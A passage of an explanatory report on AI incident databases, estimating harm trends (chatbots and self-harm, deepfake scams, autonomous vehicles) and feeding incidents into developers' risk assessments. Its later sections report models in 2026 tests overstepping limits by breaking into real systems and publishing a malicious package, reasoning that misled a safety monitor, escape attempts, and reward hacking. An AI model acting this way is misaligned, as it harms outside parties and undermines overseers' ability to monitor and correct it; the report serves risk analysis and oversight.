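The AIAAIC figure comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which studied news articles about that many of the repository's entries.

### Which harms reach a database

According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm has to pass through six filters before it appears in an incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and record it. The record then has to reach someone who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

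The pass rates of the filters multiply. If 80% of cases pass each of the six filters, 26% end up in the database, but if only half pass each one, fewer than 2% do. A modest difference in visibility at each filter can therefore make one kind of harm look more than ten times as common as another that occurs equally often.

When a robotaxi injures a pedestrian in San Francisco, the incident easily passes most of the filters. There is a victim, a damaged car and probably a police report, and local reporters are interested in robotaxis. The rejected bookkeeper's case could fail the first two filters, because the bookkeeper may not know that a model was involved. Mengesha and colleagues give a similar example, in which a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Nobody there has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the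 lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

A fall in reports can be misleading. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) notes that reports of discrimination in the AI Incident Database decreased in 2025. Hiring tools may have become fairer, but journalists may also have shifted their coverage to deepfakes and chatbots.

Language also affects the counts. Atherton (2026), one of the database's editors, describes in *AI Incident Roundup* 148 entries added between May and July. At least 15 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. After seeing reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press and found earlier cases that foreign media had largely ignored. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Other small countries may have just as many cases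 that nobody has looked for. The OECD's monitor may have less of this problem, since its recent entries include cases from Bulgaria, Viet Nam and Nigeria.

Companies also fix some failures before anyone outside notices, and Mumtaz and colleagues think the AI Incident Database probably under-represents these.

Most harms never enter incident databases, even when they are visible. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, received 537 relevant crash reports for 2024 alone under its compulsory reporting rules. Most of those crashes damaged property without injuring anyone, so newspapers probably covered few of them.

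Reports that reached the database took an average of 170 days to arrive. Recent months tend to look safer than they were because some of their incidents have not yet been reported. Mengesha and colleagues' software allows three months for late reports, which may be too short for autonomous vehicles.

### Separating use, danger and recording

The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use a system, how often that use causes harm, and how often somebody records the harm:

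**recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance of being recorded**

In a database that lists some events more than once, the last term is the average number of entries per harmful event. The table below uses invented figures to show three ways the number of records could triple from one year to the next.

| | First year | More use and more coverage | More danger | Much more use, less danger |
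|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 2 million | 1 million | 6 million |
| Harms per million uses | 100 | 100 | 300 | 50 |
| Total harms | 100 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Chance of being recorded | 10% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Records | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In the second column of figures, use doubles and the chance that an incident is recorded rises by half, so the number of records triples (2 × 1.5 = 3) although each use is as dangerous as before. In the last column, each use is half as dangerous, but three times as many people are harmed. From the records alone, a regulator deciding whether to recall a product could not learn the harm per use, and a hospital planning for patients could not learn the total harm.

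Booth reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. AI use also grew quickly over that period, and Atherton told Booth that part of the rise in recorded incidents reflected closer media attention.

Comparing shares instead of counts is one way to adjust for growing news coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, divides the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share over time. This removes the effect of more AI news, but a theme's share can fall simply because another theme has become more newsworthy.

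Abraham and colleagues try to correct the counts directly. They adjust for late reports, divide by a measure of exposure, and use Google searches to account for public attention. For autonomous vehicles, exposure is the number of miles driven in California. No comparable measure exists for deepfakes, so they use the number of people who have starred the main open-source deepfake programs on GitHub, and halve the weight of each star after two years. Starring a program is more like bookmarking it than using it, and many people who make deepfakes have probably never visited GitHub. Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models like theirs cannot determine risk on their own, and that experts should use them as one input when judging how far a type of harm has spread.

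### How Mengesha and colleagues estimate a trend

Mengesha and colleagues start with the narrower question of whether exposure and harm per exposure have risen or fallen between two periods, usually consecutive years.

The analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts: a *subject* (who or what is at risk), an *opportunity* (what exposes them to the harm), a *risk event* (the harm to count) and a *timeframe*. In the bookkeeper's case, the analyst might ask how many job applicants in Britain with a career break of over a year (subject) have their applications rated by an AI tool (opportunity) and receive a lower rating because of the break (risk event) each year (timeframe). The wording determines what the analyst counts. If the risk event were "lose an interview" instead, the analyst would also need to know what recruiters did with the ratings.

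The analyst then estimates exposure and total harm separately for each period, using the best evidence available:

- **Tier 1:** a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
- **Tier 2:** a combination of partial sources, such as surveys, user numbers and company statements.
- **Tier 3:** a plausible range from experts.
- **Tier 4:** no estimate, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

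Incident databases normally give only a minimum for total harm. The final result is only as certain as the weaker of the harm and exposure estimates, so excellent harm data cannot make up for a guess about exposure.

Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm rate, and the two trends together place the question in one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
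| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

If the data cannot show the direction of either trend, the result is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a finding because it shows governments where they lack data. It also prevents analysts from treating an empty database as evidence of safety.

Incident counts can show a trend correctly even when the totals are wrong, as long as the source misses the same share of cases each year. If a source captures a tenth of all cases in each of two years, its totals are far too low, but the percentage change between them is correct. A new reporting law or a burst of press attention between the two years could change the share of cases captured and create a false trend.

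Total harm still grows whenever exposure rises faster than the harm rate falls, so the name "mitigating" can wrongly suggest that the problem is shrinking.

### Chatbots and self-harm

In their main case, Mengesha and colleagues consider Americans who turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2024 and in 2025. They count bad responses and do not measure injuries or deaths.

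The incident databases were little help. In the OECD's monitor, a language model found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the software estimated that those 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Almost all of that estimate came from two general articles. One covered OpenAI's figure for how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which measures how many people are at risk, not how often a chatbot responded badly. The software's estimate is therefore not a reliable minimum.

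Mengesha and colleagues had to rely on a figure from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They combined ChatGPT's user numbers with its share of web traffic and of American users to estimate how many Americans use any chatbot in a given week. Their estimate rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Applying the 0.15% rate to the December figure gives about 365,000 such conversations a week, or 1.6 million over the month. The monthly totals add up to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

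OpenAI had also published test results showing how often different models gave undesired responses to such conversations. The researchers used these results to estimate that ChatGPT's default model responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these rates to every chatbot.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
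| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The paper prints the change in the harmful share upside down, as "3/1.7". Calculated directly, it is 33% divided by 60%, or about 0.56. Each conversation had become much less likely to be harmful, but the number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds. Mengesha and colleagues classify this as mitigating, with medium confidence.

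They also calculate how firm that classification is. They assume that each harm total could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5, then draw many sets of values from those ranges and classify each set. With the rounded figures above, the harm rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14%, and barely changes in the rest. To lower confidence when draws disagree, the method subtracts the 14% from the 82% and divides only the remaining 68% or so between the trajectories.

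The published weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for unclassifiable. On the same assumptions, the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation is about 82%, not 58.6%.

Those assumptions are rough, and the paper gives no formal rule for choosing them. If the harm totals could be wrong by a factor of four, the weight for "mitigating" would fall to about 31% and the weight for "unclassifiable" would rise to about 57%. But the calculation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers obtained the harm totals by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. An error in exposure would affect both and cancel out of the rate, so the rate may be more certain than the weights suggest.

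### How much depends on OpenAI

All the totals depend on the 0.15% figure. If the true share were 0.3%, there would have been 8 million harmful responses in 2025 instead of 4 million. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers for such rare events. Doubling the share in both years would leave the fall from 60% to 33% unchanged. A change in the share over time would matter more, because the researchers applied a figure from October 2025 to all of 2024.

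The fall in the harmful share depends instead on OpenAI's grading of its own models. OpenAI described the test conversations as "challenging", so ordinary conversations may go better than the 60% and 33% figures suggest. Long conversations may go worse, because a model's responses can deteriorate over thousands of messages. Several of the best-known suicides followed exchanges of that length.

Extending one company's results to all the others is also risky. ChatGPT's share of users had fallen to around 60% by the end of 2025, and Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. As a pessimistic check, suppose the other chatbots handled 40% of the exposed conversations in 2025 and still responded harmfully 60% of the time. The overall share of harmful responses would still fall from 60% in 2024 to about 44%, but users of the other chatbots would have seen no improvement. Harmful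 responses would total about 5.3 million.

An average can also hide a group whose outcomes are getting worse. Most of the well-known deaths involved teenagers. Many teenagers use companion services such as Character.AI, whose monthly users rose from 28 million in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. These services are designed to agree with users, so results for ChatGPT may be a poor guide to them. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate studies of teenagers and of these services.

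Comparing whole years also hides the improvement during 2025. By the researchers' figures, the share of bad responses fell from 60% in July to 8% in December. Even if use had doubled in that time, the monthly number of bad responses would have dropped by nearly three quarters. A legislator who read only that harm rose in 2025 might conclude that the new models had failed, when most of the harm came before their release. Monthly figures would prevent this mistake, and OpenAI has the data to produce them.

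### Cyberattacks and deepfake scams

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify two of the paper's other cases. For the first, they asked how many large financial organisations suffered data breaches in attacks that used AI. They compared two years of reports from the telecoms company Verizon, the first year ending in October 2024.

In Verizon's reports, breaches at financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, but breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In both years, organisations of unknown size accounted for about 70% of the sector's breaches, so the fall among large organisations could easily be due to missing data. The companies that contribute to the reports also change from year to year.

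No source recorded which attacks used AI. The researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated ones did, which is plausible but makes it impossible to tell whether AI made attacks more successful. Exposure was even harder to estimate because it includes failed attacks, which attackers do not announce and banks often do not report.

There is more data on deepfake investment scams, but the harm they cause is no easier to estimate. The FBI's complaint centre received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and the FBI's 2024 report had no equivalent section on AI. Many victims may not realise that a video was fake, and most never complain. Older research found that fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer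 complaints.

The AI Incident Database had 21 matching entries for 2025, which the software estimated to represent between 23 and 970,166 victims, a range too wide to support a trend. The number of people who saw the scams is unknown, and security companies' published growth figures measure different things, such as face-swap attacks or calls to contact centres. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that exposure rose faster than harm, perhaps because people had learned to recognise the scams, but they do not classify the case on that basis.

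Others have been less cautious. Abraham and colleagues recount that a 2026 post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. There may well be an enormous amount of deepfake fraud, but a growing number of news reports cannot establish how much there is or whether each attempt is more likely to succeed.

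### What better data would change

The autonomous vehicle case shows how much compulsory reporting helps. Mengesha and colleagues found that crash reports to NHTSA rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 reports per million miles, or to 0.58 of its 2024 level. The proportional fall was almost the same in the chatbot case, but the weight for mitigating is 91% here and 58.6% there, mainly because official reports leave much less doubt about the number of crashes. The mileage is still an estimate, based on figures from an industry association and from Waymo, the largest operator. Requiring every operator to report its miles would remove most of the remaining doubt.

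Regulators already receive reports of cyber breaches from banks. They could publish totals by size of organisation, and ask a fixed group of banks to count attempted attacks in the same way every year. AI developers could also publish the number of accounts they ban for attacking financial companies and the methods those attackers used. The developers' data would show more about how attackers use AI, but would not cover attackers who use open-weight models.

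Social media companies hold much of the missing information on deepfake scams. They could report how many fraudulent investment advertisements they remove and how many people saw each one before it was removed. The FBI could ask every complainant the same question about fake video or audio each year, and a regular survey could estimate how many victims never complain. Without that survey, if 5% of victims complained one year and 10% the next, fraud would appear to have doubled even if the number of victims had not changed.

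Every large chatbot provider could publish monthly figures for conversations about self-harm and for bad responses, using a common definition and separating teenagers from adults. Outside reviewers would need to grade a sample of responses, since companies have a reason to grade their own generously.

To answer the bookkeeper's question, a regulator could test the tool with paired applications to measure how often a career break lowers the rating, then use the recruitment agency's records to count how many applicants with such a break the tool rates in a year. If the break lowered the rating in 8% of pairs and the tool rated 50,000 such applicants, about 4,000 people a year would receive a lower rating because of it, even if no incident database contained a case.

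## How incident evidence changes risk assessments

An estimate that a recruitment tool marks down 4,000 applicants a year helps only if the people who run the tool act on it. Frontier developers set out what they believe about such dangers in risk assessments, which describe how a model could cause serious harm, how likely and how bad each kind of harm is, which safeguards should prevent it, and what would make the company act.

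### What an assessment contains

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes a scenario in which an autonomous model sabotages work. It names the models concerned, describes their abilities and behaviour, and supports its conclusions with numbered claims. One claim draws on experience with earlier models, and another on pre-release tests in which Anthropic found no dangerous, coherent goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts.

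An incident can weaken one such claim without affecting the others. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in the four intrusions it investigated over the summer. It already knew that its models sometimes reasoned in a biased way or acted recklessly, but it wrote in September that its view of how severe the consequences could be had changed.

| Part of the assessment | Evidence that can change it | Example from 2026 |
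|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | An event that nobody had planned for | Claude attacks real companies during a test that it cannot complete honestly |
| Likelihood | Incident counts, exposure and the share of incidents that go unnoticed | Anthropic finds a fourth intrusion that its first search missed |
| Severity | How far the harm went, or could have gone | Known faults in Claude's reasoning lead to real break-ins |
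| Safeguards | Which controls failed, and whether new ones catch the same behaviour | A monitor accepts Claude's statement that its surroundings are simulated |
| Threshold for action | Signs that the company acted too late | OpenAI continues a test for weeks after an alert |

### How one incident led to several changes

The most serious of Anthropic's cases shows how a single incident can affect most of an assessment. Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with a disposable email address and published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model took credentials from one of them and used these to enter a security company's database.

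Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules. It built one and made it a standard test before release. The test let the company compare models, but not estimate how often the behavior it measured would occur in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often customers' agents face such conditions.

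The company also added its classifier for attempted breakouts and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. Outside partners that resumed cybersecurity tests had to accept new rules. Anthropic now asks them to let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and to confirm that the task has a solution. They also have to word limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which stay clear even if someone has left a connection open and "You do not have internet access" would be false.

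Finally, Anthropic revised its published account, replacing July's view that the cases were mainly operational failures.

Developers can act on warning signs before anyone outside the company is harmed. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on another model, Mythos Preview, after seeing signs of *reward hacking*, or earning a reward without doing the task properly. It then resumed training from an earlier copy that had not learned the behaviour.

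### What the rules require

Under the EU's Code of Practice, an incident or near miss can oblige a company to update a model's report, even when it involved a similar model from another company. The break-in at Hugging Face could therefore have required OpenAI's competitors to revisit their reports. For their most capable models, signatories also provide an updated report at least every six months.

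Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and it has begun to publish separate reports on model behaviour between them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

None of these rules specifies how much an incident should change an estimate. A company could add a paragraph about the incident to its report and leave every probability unchanged. Stein and colleagues note that incident reporting in health care works best when it leads to standardised corrective actions. An AI equivalent could require a developer, after a serious incident, to revise each part of its assessment or explain why it still holds.

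### What a clean record shows

A developer often has no incidents of a particular kind to count. If a model has handled one million uses without one, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3 in a million. At that rate, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no incidents in one million uses. The same method gives the bound for the 300 staged breaches that a monitor caught without a miss. As a rule of thumb, the bound is three divided by the number of uses.

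A rate of 3 incidents per million uses may not be low, because a model used ten million times a day would cause 30 incidents a day.

The bound also assumes that the developer would have noticed every incident. If it notices only a fifth of them, the upper bound rises from 3 in a million to 15 in a million, or 150 incidents a day.

Staged breaches are one way to estimate the share of incidents that a developer notices. Another is to compare two sources. Suppose monitors caught 60 incidents and users reported 40, with 20 on both lists. The monitors caught half of the incidents that users reported. If they caught half of all incidents, there were about 120, and the developer knows of 80. The estimated total is too low if conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists, and it leaves out any kind of incident that neither source can detect.

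The calculation also assumes that every use carries the same risk and that uses are independent. A customer's script that sends the same harmless request 100,000 times adds far less evidence than 100,000 varied requests.

The same arithmetic applies to test results. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. A variant that staff had trained to cheat carried it out in 38% of runs. The error bar on that figure, from about 26% to 52%, is consistent with roughly 50 runs. If each of the other models also had about 50 runs, their results rule out only attack rates above about 6% for each model.

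### Updating an estimate after incidents

When incidents occur, a developer can combine them with what it already believed. Suppose its earlier evidence about an agent carries as much weight as observing one incident in 100,000 runs. It then observes four incidents in 200,000 new runs.

A common method represents the earlier belief as a *gamma distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate is. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the developer can update the curve by adding the new incidents to the old ones and the new runs to the old runs.

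| Evidence | Incidents | Runs | Rate per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier belief | 1 | 100,000 | 1 |
| New data | 4 | 200,000 | 2 |
| Combined | 5 | 300,000 | 1.7 |
| Combined, if half of the new incidents go unseen | 5 | 200,000 | 2.5 |

In the last row, 200,000 half-watched runs provide as much information as 100,000 fully watched ones, so the developer adds only 100,000 runs to the earlier total. The developer assumes the earlier belief was already corrected for unseen incidents.

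Five incidents still leave the rate uncertain. The 95% range is about 0.5 to 3.4 per 100,000 if the developer sees every incident, and 0.8 to 5.1 if it misses half.

The share of incidents detected matters if the developer has promised to restrict the agent once the incident rate exceeds 2 per 100,000. If monitoring detects every incident, the probability that the rate is above that limit is about 29%. If it misses half of them, the probability is about 63%. The same four incidents could therefore justify either restricting the agent or leaving it running, depending on how many others went undetected. The developer should also decide in advance what probability of exceeding the limit would trigger the restriction, or it may be tempted to choose a threshold that lets the agent keep running.

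The assumption of a constant rate does not hold across models. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, four earlier models took a severely harmful action in 21% to 39% of runs, while Mythos 5 did so in 82%. A prediction based on the earlier models would have been far too low. A developer can give old evidence less weight when it releases a new model, for instance by counting 100,000 old runs as 10,000, but how much less is a matter of judgement.

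The assumption can also fail when people start using a system differently. If customers start giving an agent access to their bank accounts, its record of booking meetings provides little evidence about the new risk.

Real incident data are also less tidy than the example. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about 4 runs per 100,000 transcripts. But the search missed the transcripts that contained a seventh run, and all seven runs came from tests built by one partner. The rate was presumably far higher than this in that partner's tests and far lower in properly sealed tests.

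### Catastrophes and their precursors

Counting catastrophes cannot produce a useful estimate of how likely they are, because society cannot wait for several to happen. A short record without one is weak evidence of safety. Even if the probability of a catastrophe were 63% a year, there would be a 5% chance of three years passing without one.

Analysts can instead divide the path to a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. The figures below are invented.

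| Step | Probability, given the steps before it | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet against the rules | 1 in 10,000 runs | Network logs and staged breaches |
| It attacks someone else's system | 1 in 50 | A few incidents, and simulations |
| Nobody stops the attack in time | 1 in 2 | Detection times and rehearsals |
| The damage is catastrophic | Unknown | Expert judgement, and exercises with likely targets |

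Multiplying the first three probabilities gives one unstopped attack per million runs, so a developer with ten million runs a year should expect ten. The annual probability of a catastrophe is about 0.1% if one in 10,000 such attacks would be catastrophic, and about 10% if one in 100 would be.

The last step is the weakest part of the estimate because the incidents of 2026 provide almost no evidence about it. More precise data on the first three steps cannot reduce that hundredfold uncertainty, but exercises with hospitals or electricity companies might, by showing how much damage a determined agent could do to their systems.

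Incidents and near misses are useful because they provide evidence about the steps that can lead to a serious accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used them this way since 1979. When a power plant reports a fault, the commission's analysts calculate the probability that it would have led to reactor core damage, given what had already failed. They call the event a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million. The calculation relies on detailed models of how a plant's safety systems depend on each other, and AI developers have no comparable models for AI agents.

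Near misses need careful interpretation because one control failed and the one that worked may have done so by luck. In Anthropic's January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a configuration mistake had disabled the command for doing so. It tried seven more times and eventually broke into an outsider's computer. If the command had worked, the run would have ended harmlessly, and Anthropic might never have learned that the test was connected to the internet.

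The steps can also share a cause. Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation helped it justify the attack, and its written reasoning then misled the monitor meant to catch such attacks. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic hid the reasoning from it. An analyst who multiplied the chance of an attack by the monitor's usual miss rate would have underestimated the danger.

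### Risks that developers overlook

A developer cannot estimate the probability of a scenario that it never listed. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025; not the Rao who led NIST's monitoring study) compared the risks that developers document with harms that have occurred. It used 461,181 *model cards*, the descriptions developers publish alongside their models, collected from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 83% of those the developer had left the template's placeholder text unchanged.

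The other cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including many duplicates. A language model sorted these mentions and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database into seven categories.

| Category | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
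| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

The share of incidents involving malicious use was more than five times its share of developers' mentions. Malicious use made up 17% of academic researchers' mentions, which was closer to its share of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers find such harm hard to foresee because it depends on what people do with a model.

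The gap is probably real, but the percentages are less precise than they look. Uneven news coverage skews the incident column. Developers often copy risk sections from other cards, so a few popular texts heavily influence the developers' column. Most cards on Hugging Face also describe small or modified models, and frontier developers' assessments are much longer. A fairer comparison would check, for each incident, whether the documentation for the model involved had mentioned that risk.

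Incidents can make vague risk entries in model cards more useful. The card for one video-generating model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", which could lead to many harms and gives a safety team little to work on. The AI Incident Database describes how fraudsters used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. A developer that read this case could write a specific scenario, test whether its model would help someone carry it out, and estimate how many people might lose money. Rao and colleagues recommend that every documented risk describe the situation in which the harm could occur.

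Researchers have paid less attention to how such evidence should feed back into an assessment. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues examine how companies plan for, identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks. To keep the scope manageable, they leave out monitoring, review, recording and reporting, the activities that would connect an incident to those earlier stages. They also warn that an area with few listed problems may simply be poorly understood.

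Feedback from incidents can fail to reach the planning stage, when a company sets its safety goals and decides how much risk it will accept. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a goal that no single failure should cause loss of life. Anthropic found after its July incidents that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Repairing the configuration would fix the immediate fault, but a company that used the incident to revise its goals might also require at least two independent barriers in every test.

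Mismatched categories can also keep incident evidence from reaching risk assessors. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of past incidents as an open problem. If a company's incident team files the PyPI case under "misconfiguration", the staff who assess the model's tendency to act recklessly may never see it.

Staff sometimes dismiss the evidence. Anthropic found that human reviewers had rejected some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It has since tightened the rules for dismissing a warning.

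### Whether the changes worked

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed or paused some training and releases and had offered some models to selected partners first. Such pauses give a company time to fix problems, but they don't show that the fixes work.

The clearest restriction is Anthropic's suspension of live internet access for its internal evaluations, which Southern reported in October. Staff can check that access is blocked by trying to connect from inside a test. Waiting for incidents would be a poor check, because Anthropic took about ten weeks to find the false homicide tip, longer than the eight weeks between its October announcement and early December.

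The suspension also came late. Anthropic disclosed its first three intrusions on 30 July, and in August its agents submitted 19 visa applications to a live government website. The company had applied the lessons of the July incidents too narrowly, concentrating on hacking tests and its riskiest training while other evaluations could still reach the real web.

Anthropic tested new and existing safeguards by replaying old incidents, with mixed results. Its new live monitors passed. The company also tested the existing classifier that supervises Claude when it writes software for customers, although that classifier was not designed for this kind of failure. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. When blocked, Mythos 5 often tried something similar, and Anthropic did not test enough to know how often that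 would succeed.

The best evidence that a change works comes from a training experiment. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions. One was trained on tasks that were impossible to complete properly and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Staff worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and they found the version trained without them more usable. That version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it.

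After the incidents, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it on a wider set of such tasks. In simulated scenarios, the copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both had started from the same point, so the extra tasks are a likely reason for the difference. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. The company had seen a small sign of the problem but had set no threshold that required it to stop.

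Newer models appear to behave better. In another simulation, Mythos 5 tried to escape its test environment in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Several things changed between these models, so it is unclear which change helped. However, Opus 5 did worse than the original model in one replay, where it almost never backed away from an attack.

All of this evidence comes from tests, most of them simulated, and Anthropic has not published a rate of real incidents before and after its changes. Cutting internet access protects outsiders, but it may make future tests harder to interpret because a model that concludes its surroundings are fake will be right more often. Anthropic suspects that training in simulations already makes its models too quick to reach that conclusion. To learn how they behave in real settings, it will have to rely more on monitoring the agents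 its customers use.
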